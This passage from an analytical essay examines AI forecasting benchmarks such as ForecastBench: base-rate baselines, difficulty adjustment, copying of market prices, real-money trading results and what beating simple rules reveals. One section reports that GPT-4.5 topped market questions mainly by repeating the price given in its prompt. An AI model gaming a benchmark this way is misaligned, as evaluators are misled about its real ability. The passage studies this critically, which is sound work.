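The scores cover 422 forecasts but only about 105 questions, since most questions had four resolution dates. All the forecasts were due on the same day. Karger and colleagues treat questions as independent in their statistical tests and acknowledge that this could overstate their confidence, but they expect the variety of sources to limit the problem. It could still be serious within a source. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so about 20 share-price questions from a single day contain much less information than 20 independent ones.

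The models also answered paired questions, such as whether temperatures would rise at two French weather stations. People didn't answer these, so Karger and colleagues multiplied people's probabilities for the two individual questions as if the events were independent, which is a poor assumption for weather stations in the same country. Even so, with the paired questions included, the public scored better than the best model across dataset and market questions, 0.096 to 0.130. The superforecasters scored 0.076.

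### A base rate for each kind of question

Murphy tested a stronger baseline than always forecasting 50%. It forecasts the base rate for the question's source and subtype, without a language model. The test used 200 dataset questions from two rounds, due on 26 October and 9 November 2025, with 591 resolved outcomes at horizons of up to 90 days.

Murphy compared this rule with three AI systems that had submitted forecasts to ForecastBench and with his own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). BLF searches for information step by step, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it goes. Grok and Foresight each took part in only one of the two rounds, so the table gives the rule's Brier Index on the questions each system answered (higher is better):

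| System | Rounds | System's Brier Index | Base-rate rule | Skill against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | Both | 62.7 | 58.3 | 0.20 |
| Cassi | Both | 59.6 | 58.3 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | October | 61.4 | 56.7 | 0.21 |
| Foresight-32B | November | 57.6 | 59.9 | −0.12 |

BLF and Grok were significantly better than the rule. Cassi scored better than the rule and Foresight scored worse, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Cassi ranked first among AI systems on ForecastBench's leaderboard in April 2026, so even a leading system might not clearly beat a table of historical frequencies on these questions.

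BLF's result is less certain than Grok's because Murphy ran the system after the outcomes were known, whereas the other three submitted their forecasts in advance. He chose a model whose training data ended before the questions and filtered its search results by date. In an audit of the October round, a second AI model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results BLF received.

The base-rate rule is also crude. It gives the same probability to every question of a given subtype, so it can't reflect one country's recent riots or the current temperature at one station. A rule fitted to each series and adjusted for the season and the horizon would probably do better. BLF could retrieve share prices and other historical data, so some of its lead may come from calculations that such a rule would also make.

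The rule's index of 58.3 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.174. If a similar rule had scored about 0.17 in the 2024 human round, measuring skill against it would lower the superforecasters' skill from 0.53 to 0.31, Claude's from 0.45 to 0.19 and the public's from 0.39 to 0.10. These figures are rough because the rounds had different questions, but they suggest that base rates account for much of the apparent skill, especially the public's.

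Leaderboard scores from 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, also suggest that elaborate research added little on dataset questions. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately without search or tools, scored 61.5 on the adjusted Brier Index, as did Cassi, which searches for current information and combines several models. Superforecasters scored 63.9.

### ForecastBench's own naive forecaster

ForecastBench has its own naive forecaster, but its performance on dataset questions is unclear. Karger and colleagues' published code has a folder for "naive and dummy forecasters", and the project's issue list has a "naive forecaster" label. Neither their paper nor the Forecasting Research Institute's announcements explain what rule the forecaster applies to each template or report how it ranks against AI systems and superforecasters.

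The paper does describe a "naive forecast" for missing answers, which may be something different. When a model gives no forecast for a dataset question, the benchmark enters 50%. This barely worsens the model's score on a question about a share price but worsens it a lot on one about a swimming record. The best models answered every question, so the rule didn't affect their scores.

Murphy's base-rate rule is therefore the closest published substitute. His comparison doesn't show where the rule would rank on the leaderboard, because his scores aren't adjusted for question difficulty. Foresight, for example, scored 57.6 on his questions but 61.1 on the adjusted leaderboard, which also covered more questions.

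### Adjusting for harder and easier questions

Murphy finds that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in scores. On dataset questions, ForecastBench corrects for this with its separate estimates of forecaster and question effects. A difficult question has a high question effect, which the adjustment subtracts:

adjusted score = score − question effect + average question effect

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.12 on questions from 2024, and a new AI system scores 0.15 on questions from 2026. An older model scored 0.16 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on the 2026 questions. Under the adjustment, the 2026 questions count as 0.04 harder, so the new system would have scored 0.11 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters.

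But the older model may have done worse in 2026 partly because its knowledge was out of date. If that explains half of its decline, the 2026 questions are harder by only 0.02. The new system's score on the 2024 questions would then have been 0.13, slightly worse than the superforecasters'. So the ranking can depend on why an older model's score changed.

ForecastBench tries to prevent this error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that models stop counting towards the difficulty estimates once their training data is more than a year old. This reduces the bias, but connecting July 2024 with mid-2026 then takes a chain of several models, and each link adds uncertainty.

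The adjustment also assumes that a difficult question worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount. This can't be exactly right, since a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Good and mediocre forecasters may both score about 0.25 on share prices but differ widely on riots. Drawing equally on the five sources helps by keeping the mix of questions fairly stable from round to round.

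Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by raw Brier score. Even at 0.91, close competitors can still be in the wrong order.

### AI systems draw level

In autumn 2025, the institute projected from past progress that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026, with a 95% interval from November 2025 to April 2027. The institute reports that AI did so in May 2026.

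An earlier comparison avoided the difficulty adjustment by scoring an AI system and superforecasters on the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.1076 for the system on the July 2024 set and 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores appear to weight every forecast equally, in which case dataset questions account for about 85% of the weight. However, the system answered long after July 2024, so the result depends on how well its developers kept later information out. The paper also describes ForecastBench as relatively easy.

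The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 announcement of likely parity with superforecasters mostly on the main leaderboard, which includes market questions. It tested whether each leading system was as accurate as they were. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 14% of the time. The tests therefore found no clear difference, but they don't prove that the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate.

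On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The top places went to three systems from the company Torchcast, which combine its own models with commercial ones. If AI systems were generally less accurate than the superforecasters, it is very unlikely that so many would rank above them by luck. But if 34 systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, we would expect about 17 to rank above them, so we can't tell from the count alone whether AI systems are better or only equally good.

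A system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after its first submission. Its first score therefore comes mostly from seven-day forecasts, where an up-to-date riot count or a weather forecast is especially useful. One unusual week in the stock market can also affect the scores of many of its answers at once. The institute considers these early rankings robust, though a system's rank can change as more questions resolve.

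Such moves have happened before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, according to Good Judgment, but only one still did in April. This supports caution about early scores, though the later count of 17 is stronger evidence than the earlier count of four.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment argues that dataset questions favour AI because they offer plenty of data, clear base rates and quick feedback. The institute largely agrees, saying that these questions reward looking up data and establishing base rates. Good Judgment adds that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. This is a fair objection to using the scores to measure political judgment, but it doesn't make the AI systems' forecasts less accurate.

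Its second complaint is that AI developers can now study the templates and resolution sources, whereas superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. This could be a large advantage, because Karger and colleagues also publish past questions and outcomes. A developer can count how often each template resolved Yes and give a model those base rates. Murphy found that such base rates made a negligible difference to BLF, which could find better data itself, but less capable systems might gain more.

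Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects most strongly to comparing improving AI systems with a single human round from 2024. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although teamwork and updating are important to their method. The criticism about teamwork is only partly right, since the superforecasters could discuss their forecasts in the second half of the exercise. But they didn't work in established teams, and Good Judgment says even its smallest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round.

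Larger teams would probably help more on some templates than others. Sixteen people could check one another's riot counts and correct mistakes about a record's history, but they would have little to discuss about whether a share price will rise in the next week.

Some superforecasters raised similar concerns in a survey the institute published in February 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. One respondent pointed out that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

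Besides the weakening extrapolation from 2024, the institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that more resolved questions could change the results. It thinks the evidence supports parity better than AI superiority. Long-range accuracy is also largely untested, because the three-year forecasts from the first round won't resolve until July 2027.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with quantiles, such as the value that an inflation rate has a 90% chance of staying below. The new round would allow a direct comparison with superforecasters on the same questions. New question templates would reduce the advantage from studying old ones, but could make scores harder to compare with those from earlier rounds.

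Good Judgment doubts that the new round will solve the problem if it repeats the 2024 design. It would prefer an ongoing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

Results from the new superforecaster round don't appear to have been released by early December 2026. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions such as ForecastBench's. General-purpose models were about six months behind them.

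## Repeating the crowd's price

A forecaster who repeats a market's current price also predicts no change, but in traders' opinion rather than in the world. If traders expected a contract priced at 30 cents to reach 40 cents next week, they could profit by buying it today, and their purchases would push the price up until the expected gain disappeared. If traders remove every predictable gain this way, today's price is the best forecast of next week's price, as in a random walk. The argument is weaker on Metaculus, where nobody earns money by correcting a predictable drift.

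Today's price can be the best forecast of a later price even if the price usually moves. In the earlier example, a leader leaves office at a rate of 0.2 a year. A contract that pays out if the leader goes within two years should start at 33%, whereas a status-quo forecaster would say 0%. After one year, there is an 18% chance that the leader has gone and the price is 100%, and an 82% chance that the leader is still in office and the price has fallen to 18%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two prices average 33%, the same as the starting price.

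A crowd price is a far stronger baseline than a base rate because it differs from question to question. For example, one market question cited by the Forecasting Research Institute is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If nobody does, a pooled rate of 30% scores 0.09 on that question and a price of 2% scores 0.0004. Questions with an obvious answer are common. According to Dominus, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions. The price also reflects recent news, which a historical frequency leaves out.

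### The price in the prompt

On market questions, the freeze value is the crowd price on the day the organisers built the question set. In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues ran AI models with and without the freeze value, and the most accurate models overall all had it. The superforecasters also had it, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

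The results also include the Imputed Forecaster, a mechanical entry that answers every market question with the crowd price from the due date. ForecastBench uses the same price to fill in any market question a model skips. Karger and colleagues concede that this treatment of missing answers may look generous, but they chose it so that nobody could gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the platforms' websites.

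The Imputed Forecaster is a harder baseline to beat than the freeze value because it uses the price on the forecast due date, ten days later. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculates a Brier score of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the freeze value. If prices are well calibrated on both dates, the expected improvement equals the average squared movement in the price. The gain of 0.0076 would then mean that prices typically moved by about nine percentage points in those ten days.

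### A tie that depended on unresolved questions

On the 76 market questions that Karger and colleagues scored in the 2024 human round, the Imputed Forecaster did as well as the superforecasters and better than every leading model:

| Forecaster | Price available | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed Forecaster | Due-date price | 0.073 |
| Superforecasters | Freeze value | 0.074 |
| Public | Freeze value | 0.089 |
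| GPT-4 Turbo | Freeze value | 0.095 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall | Freeze value | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 0.133 |

On the larger set that only models answered, with 897 market forecasts, the Imputed Forecaster scored 0.048 and the best AI entry 0.068.

These scores favoured copying because many questions were still open, and ForecastBench scored forecasts on open questions by their squared distance from the crowd's latest price. Suppose the price is 30% on the due date and 32% some months later. Someone who copied the first price scores 0.0004, while someone who saw that the event was unlikely and said 10% scores 0.048. If the event never happens, their final scores are 0.09 and 0.01. A forecaster who spots the crowd's mistake therefore gets a worse provisional score until the crowd corrects it. This problem doesn't arise when the crowd is right, because departing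 from a correct price worsens the score by the same amount on average whether the benchmark uses later prices or outcomes.

The tie had ended by August 2026, when 57 of the round's market questions had resolved. On those questions, Dominus gives 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the due-date price, a skill score of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the lead could be very small. The sample includes only questions that resolved within about two years, and the crowd may be better or worse at long-range ones.

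*AIA Forecaster* gives a score of 0.096 for the price alone on the original 76 questions, much worse than the Imputed Forecaster's 0.073, most likely because it used the freeze value. Its score for the public also differs from Karger and colleagues', so other details of the calculation may differ too. By this measure, the superforecasters clearly improved on the price they saw, while the best models only matched it.

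### GPT-4.5's shortcut

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all the models on market questions, although several newer models had entered. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated the freeze value, the market price supplied with each question. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

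GPT-4.5 had no search tool and no news, so it had no other source for the latest prices. Copying is therefore the only plausible explanation for such close agreement. The institute points out that a forecaster with internet access could have copied a better price, one that was ten days newer.

Copying the market price also hides progress. The best score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw the price and by 0.036 among models that didn't. A model that repeats the price already gets most of the available accuracy, and a better model that also repeats it gets the same score.

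### What copying earns on the leaderboard

ForecastBench's main leaderboard adjusts market scores for difficulty by using the price itself:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − due-date price's Brier score

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the price, and anyone who submits the due-date price scores exactly zero. To turn the result into a Brier Index, ForecastBench adds back the price's average score over all market questions, C:

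Brier Index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published a re-analysis of the benchmark that month, used this formula to calculate the score for copying the crowd's price. Submitting the due-date price gives (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3. Submitting the freeze value adds 0.0076 to the figure under the square root and gives 70.93. The table compares these values with some actual entries. The adjusted scores for the baseline models are calculated from their index values.

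| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Copying the freeze value | 0.0076 | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models with the freeze value | about 0.025 | 68.1 |
| The same models without it | about 0.158 | 51.5 |

A forecaster can score above 70 on the index by copying one number from the prompt, whereas always forecasting 50% scores 50. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than 70.93.

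The index can also change when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' value fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. C had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder for the market. The superforecasters' adjusted score did not change, so Dominus recommends quoting that score and drawing the copying line on the leaderboard.

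ForecastBench has a second leaderboard for models without tools. It estimates the difficulty of market questions statistically, as ForecastBench does for dataset questions. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is a fair standard only for systems that can look things up. It also plans to retire this leaderboard, which has been the main public record of how well models forecast without a price.

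### The test of 527 entries

Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. It resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how far chance could move the entry's average adjusted score. With so many tests, some entries would look better or worse than the price by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

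Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) were the two entries that beat the price before the correction. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and if all of them were exactly as good as the price, about two would still appear to beat it by chance.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The benchmark included superforecasters from the start as its human standard, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had just ranked first on market questions. Choosing the leader from a large field and then testing it on largely the same results makes a low p-value more likely.

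Dominus also describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test is based on the adjusted score, which uses the newer due-date price. An entry that copied the freeze value perfectly on thousands of questions would probably be among the 442. On the published index, which gives a rough idea of the difference, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below the line for copying the freeze value, and 239 were at or below the line for copying the due-date price.

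Some entries may also be better than the price even though none beats it by a statistically significant margin. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.02 over a market, and about four times as many for a lead of 0.01. A lead of 0.02 is large, equivalent to disagreeing with every price by 14 percentage points and being right about the true probability each time (0.14² is roughly 0.02). Many entries with smaller but real advantages would go undetected.

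### How much the price is worth to a model

The clearest evidence in Dominus's analysis comes from ForecastBench's baseline models, which answered the same questions with and without the crowd's price (the "freeze value"). Across 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, including the price raised the Brier Index by a median of 15.7 points per run and improved it in 29 of the runs. Without the price, the models scored 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

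When given the crowd's price, the models scored 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.93. Changing a well-calibrated price by an amount e, without knowing anything the crowd doesn't, worsens the expected Brier score by e². The gap corresponds to a Brier difference of about 0.017, the same loss of accuracy as shifting every price by 13 percentage points in a random direction. The models evidently stayed fairly close to the price, but their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

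This experiment covers only models given simple prompts. The outside teams near the top of the leaderboard use search and other tools, and they haven't published matched results with and without the price.

An entry could also improve its position by answering a different mix of questions, because forecasters in general trail the market by less where it is uncertain. On a question priced at 2%, even someone who knows that the event is impossible can gain only 0.0004 by saying 0%, while someone who says 12% can expect to lose 0.01. Half of the market questions are nearly settled, so the average mostly reflects who avoids such mistakes. Dominus checked whether the question mix explained the superforecasters' lead by reweighting their questions to match the wider pool, and the lead hardly changed.

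### Cassi AI's result on market questions

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first model to do so. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. The system breaks each question into smaller ones before it searches for information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

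The institute considers the result important because market questions often require judgment about one-off events. But Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.0047 in adjusted score, and both 95% intervals are more than 0.03 wide, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The date of the leaderboard change is also less meaningful than it looks. Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on 29 June, exactly 50 days after the 10 May date in the entry's name, and ForecastBench makes new entries wait 50 days before they appear. The AI lead therefore arrived with a new entry's debut instead of building gradually.

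Good Judgment complained that the announcement didn't examine whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or gathering market prices indirectly. Cassi's system can't just be repeating the due-date price, because that would give it an adjusted score of zero. It could still be starting from the price and adjusting it, as superforecasters did.

Good Judgment also doubts what some of the market questions measure. Two of the institute's examples are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A system can forecast both largely from sports statistics and temperature data. Beating the price on a mixed set that includes such questions is therefore weak evidence of political judgment in particular.

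### AI against prices on real-money markets

Studies outside ForecastBench's leaderboard give a mixed picture. The system in *AIA Forecaster* comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater and has access to search. *Prophet Arena* is a benchmark of Kalshi markets described by Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Questions | AI's Brier score | Price's Brier score |
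|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, ForecastBench market questions, price withheld | 76 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Bridgewater, the same questions, price supplied | 76 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| Bridgewater, heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Bridgewater, live markets, price withheld | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| *Prophet Arena*, GPT-5, price supplied | 1,367 events | 0.184 | 0.187 |

Bridgewater's system beat the market price on ForecastBench's questions but did worse than it on a larger set about politics, economics and technology. The larger set excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, and prices are probably more accurate where more people trade. Its 1,610 questions come from 322 markets at five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. Both tests were run after the events, but an audit estimated that only about 1.65% of the search results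 contained later information, too little to change the scores much.

The live test in August 2025 had no such problem, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. The system scored slightly better than the market price, but with 64 questions the difference was not statistically significant. The questions were also short-range, since they came from markets open in mid-August that had closed by 26 August. Without search, the same system scored 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

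In *Prophet Arena*, all the models saw recent news and the market's prices. Repeating the market's price would have scored 0.187, better than four of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight. The fifth, GPT-5, beat that score by 0.003, which is half the margin of error on GPT-5's score. Sports made up 76% of the events and politics 7%, so the results are weak evidence about political forecasting.

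Whether AI appears to beat the crowd can also depend on how long before the outcome the two are compared. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them as events approached, because traders absorbed breaking news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours, when access to live information matters most.

### Profits and losses

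Betting results are another way to compare AI forecasts with prices. None of the five models in *Prophet Arena* would have made money by betting a dollar on every market. GPT-5 would have got back 94 cents per dollar on average. This rule makes a model bet even where it agrees with the price, so it can lose money overall even if its disagreements with the price were useful. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe another trial, in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged about 1%. The gap suggests that trading decisions and market conditions mattered as well as forecasting accuracy.

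More recent results look better for AI. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June 2026 on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. Unlike the models in *Prophet Arena*, it bets only where its AI's forecast indicates that the market price is wrong. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

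That return is about 55,000 times the original stake. At fair odds, a trader has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake that much, however they bet. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a return for any one person chosen in advance, but among millions of users a few might manage it if enough of them took extreme risks. Those few would be the people on a list of the best returns. FutureSearch's gain is smaller, and a few months of trading could produce it by chance.

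If AI systems find mistakes in prices and trade on them, they make the prices more accurate. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI use is spreading rapidly on Kalshi and Polymarket, and that one of Preseen's founders expects AI systems to dominate such sites soon. A forecaster who repeats the price would then benefit from other people's AI systems, and a model could fall behind the crowd even if its own forecasts stayed just as accurate.

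### Interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's rate decisions are a hard test because large financial markets price them continuously. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on research in which the market's leading forecast was right about every decision studied. Forecasters can still beat such a market by giving the correct outcome a higher probability. If the market prices that outcome at 92%, the market scores 0.0064, while a forecaster who said 99% scores 0.0001.

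The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information from the AI. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it. Before the September 2025 meeting, the AI cited Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it said it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

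The evidence is thin. Good Judgment's account doesn't give the number of Fed meetings, but the Fed schedules only eight a year, so there were at most about 14. For many of them, everyone expected the same decision.

Superforecasters appear to have done better than the market. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%.

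This one success doesn't show that certainty was justified. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 96%. The superforecasters may have known it was, or may have been slightly overconfident and lucky.

Good Judgment's other example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices can't avoid such overreactions. This is true of a system that copies prices, but one that treats them as one piece of evidence could learn to discount sudden swings.

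### Matching a price without copying it

Two forecasters can be equally accurate while giving quite different probabilities. In the live test, Bridgewater's system had no access to the main prediction-market websites. Over 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the average squared difference between its probability and the price was 0.052, or a typical gap of 23 percentage points. Yet on the 64 markets that closed, it was about as accurate as the price. So an AI that matches the market's score, as the one in the Federal Reserve test did, may not have copied the price. The evidence that it relied on prices in that test comes from its own explanations.

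Close agreement on individual questions is stronger evidence of copying, but forecasters can also agree without copying. Those who read the same polls or the same central-bank statement should reach similar probabilities. Agreement is especially likely on nearly settled questions. Two people working independently might both give a Mars landing by 2030 a 1% chance. Since half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, any well-informed forecaster's probabilities will often be within half a percentage point of the market price and will correlate highly with market prices.

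Dominus found that nine of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.99 with the market price. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of a price on 67% of its forecasts. These figures are suspicious, but we can't tell from them whether a system copied the freeze value, looked up a newer price or reached the same view from the news. GPT-4.5's case is clearer because the prompt was its only source of current information.

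Withholding the price is a better test than measuring agreement. On ForecastBench's market questions, copying the freeze value alone would have scored 0.096. Bridgewater's system scored 0.085 without the price, so it could forecast well on its own, and 0.075 with it, so it also used the crowd's opinion.

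## What beating a simple rule shows about understanding

Someone who understands a government knows who holds power in it, what those people want and what they are able to do. A simple rule contains none of this, and sceptics can build an argument on that fact:

1. A simple rule reaches a certain score on a set of political questions.
2. The rule has no model of political actors or their motives.
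3. So when an AI reaches the same score, its score is no evidence that it has such a model.

The argument shows that a forecaster can reach that score without a model of political actors, but not that the AI lacks one, because an average score leaves out most of the information in the individual forecasts.

### One score, two kinds of forecast

Suppose ten of 100 governments fall within a year. Forecasting a 0% chance for every government scores 0.10. An analyst picks out 20 governments as shaky, and eight of them fall, along with two of the other 80. The analyst gives each shaky government a 70% chance of falling and each of the others a 16% chance. These forecasts also score 0.10.

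The analyst clearly knew something about which governments would fall. The chance that 20 governments picked at random would include at least eight of the ten that fell is less than 1 in 10,000. But the analyst exaggerated the danger, as Tetlock's experts did, and this cancelled the benefit of knowing more. If the analyst had given the two groups probabilities of 40% and 2.5%, which match how often governments in each group fell, the score would have been 0.068.

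Checking calibration alone would also miss this kind of knowledge. In the papal conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving each of five front-runners 10% is better informed but miscalibrated, because one of the five won, which is a rate of 20%.

An average score also depends on which questions leave the most room for improvement. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the rest scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another who gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. Someone who foresaw every coup could therefore rank below someone who was fairly good at predicting close elections.

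### What goes into a simple rule

A base rate summarises what people did, so it reflects their motives even though it doesn't model them. If prime ministers usually survive confidence votes, one reason may be that their own party fears an early election. A forecaster who understands this will often give the same probability as one calculated from past votes. The two should differ only when something unusual happens, such as a coalition partner leaving the government. Skilled forecasters also deliberately start from base rates, so one would expect them to agree with the rule in ordinary cases.

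Someone also has to choose the past cases, and a forecaster who keeps choosing good reference classes in advance shows knowledge even if the final number comes from a table. Bridgewater's system, described in *AIA Forecaster*, uses research to help with this choice. It makes ten forecasts for each question, and another AI agent looks for disagreements between them, for example about the right base rate, and searches for information to resolve them. This step improved the score only slightly, from 0.1140 for a plain average of the ten forecasts to 0.1125. Either the forecasts rarely disagreed about anything important or the searches seldom resolved the disagreements.

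### Other ways to beat the rule

A forecaster can also beat a simple rule by finding information quickly, without any insight into political actors. In Telling the Future, de Neufville writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board and followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. The British start-up Mantic gives its AI paywalled datasets, according to the Hindustan Times. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament tended to score higher if they used more research services, with a correlation of 0.42. That correlation may arise only because better developers use more services, but all this fits the view that fast research accounts for much of AI's advantage.

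Bridgewater's results show how much accuracy can come from search and arithmetic. On 498 ForecastBench questions, its system scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with it. Multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by √3 then improved the score to 0.108. This correction turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19% whatever the question is about, and it supplied about two fifths of the total improvement.

A statistical model called BIN separates the effects of bias, information and noise on forecast accuracy. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them. Researchers applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, where training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters had all improved accuracy. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*,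 about half of the improvement came from less noise. Commoncog quotes the rest of the estimate, which attributes a quarter to less bias and a quarter to more information.

So only about a quarter of those gains could reflect new insight, and some of that quarter may have come from better research. The split is a rule of thumb for what the project's methods added and doesn't describe everything that superforecasters know. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* found that averaging several forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a developer can improve an AI's score by averaging several of its forecasts. Training can also work in different ways. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model rewarded for its Brier score gained the most information, while another reward worked more by reducing bias.

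To check whether an AI beat a simple rule because it looked things up, an analyst can give the rule the same data. For example, if the AI beats a rule based on a country's yearly riot frequency but not one that uses this month's count so far, its advantage probably came from the count.

### Why scoring only the upheavals fails

Since a no-change rule is always wrong when the status quo breaks, it is tempting to score forecasters on those cases alone. The 100 governments show what goes wrong. The analyst in this table gives the corrected probabilities of 40% and 2.5%:

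| Forecaster | Score on all 100 | Score on the 10 that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.068 | 0.478 |
| Base rate, 10% each | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| No change, 0% each | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Alarmist, 90% each | 0.730 | 0.010 |

The alarmist knows nothing about any particular government and is by far the worst forecaster overall, but looks almost perfect if judged only on the ten that fell.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that arises when the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe. Always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy, and an honest forecaster has to choose between accuracy and reputation. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster used everything that was predictable about a series of numbers, and another added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error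 was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the exaggerated forecasts were more accurate there. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because good forecasts are then close to the extreme outcomes too. It is therefore a particular danger in politics, where much is hard to predict.

Giving upheavals extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If an analyst counts errors on events that happened w times as heavily as other errors, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting

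f = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

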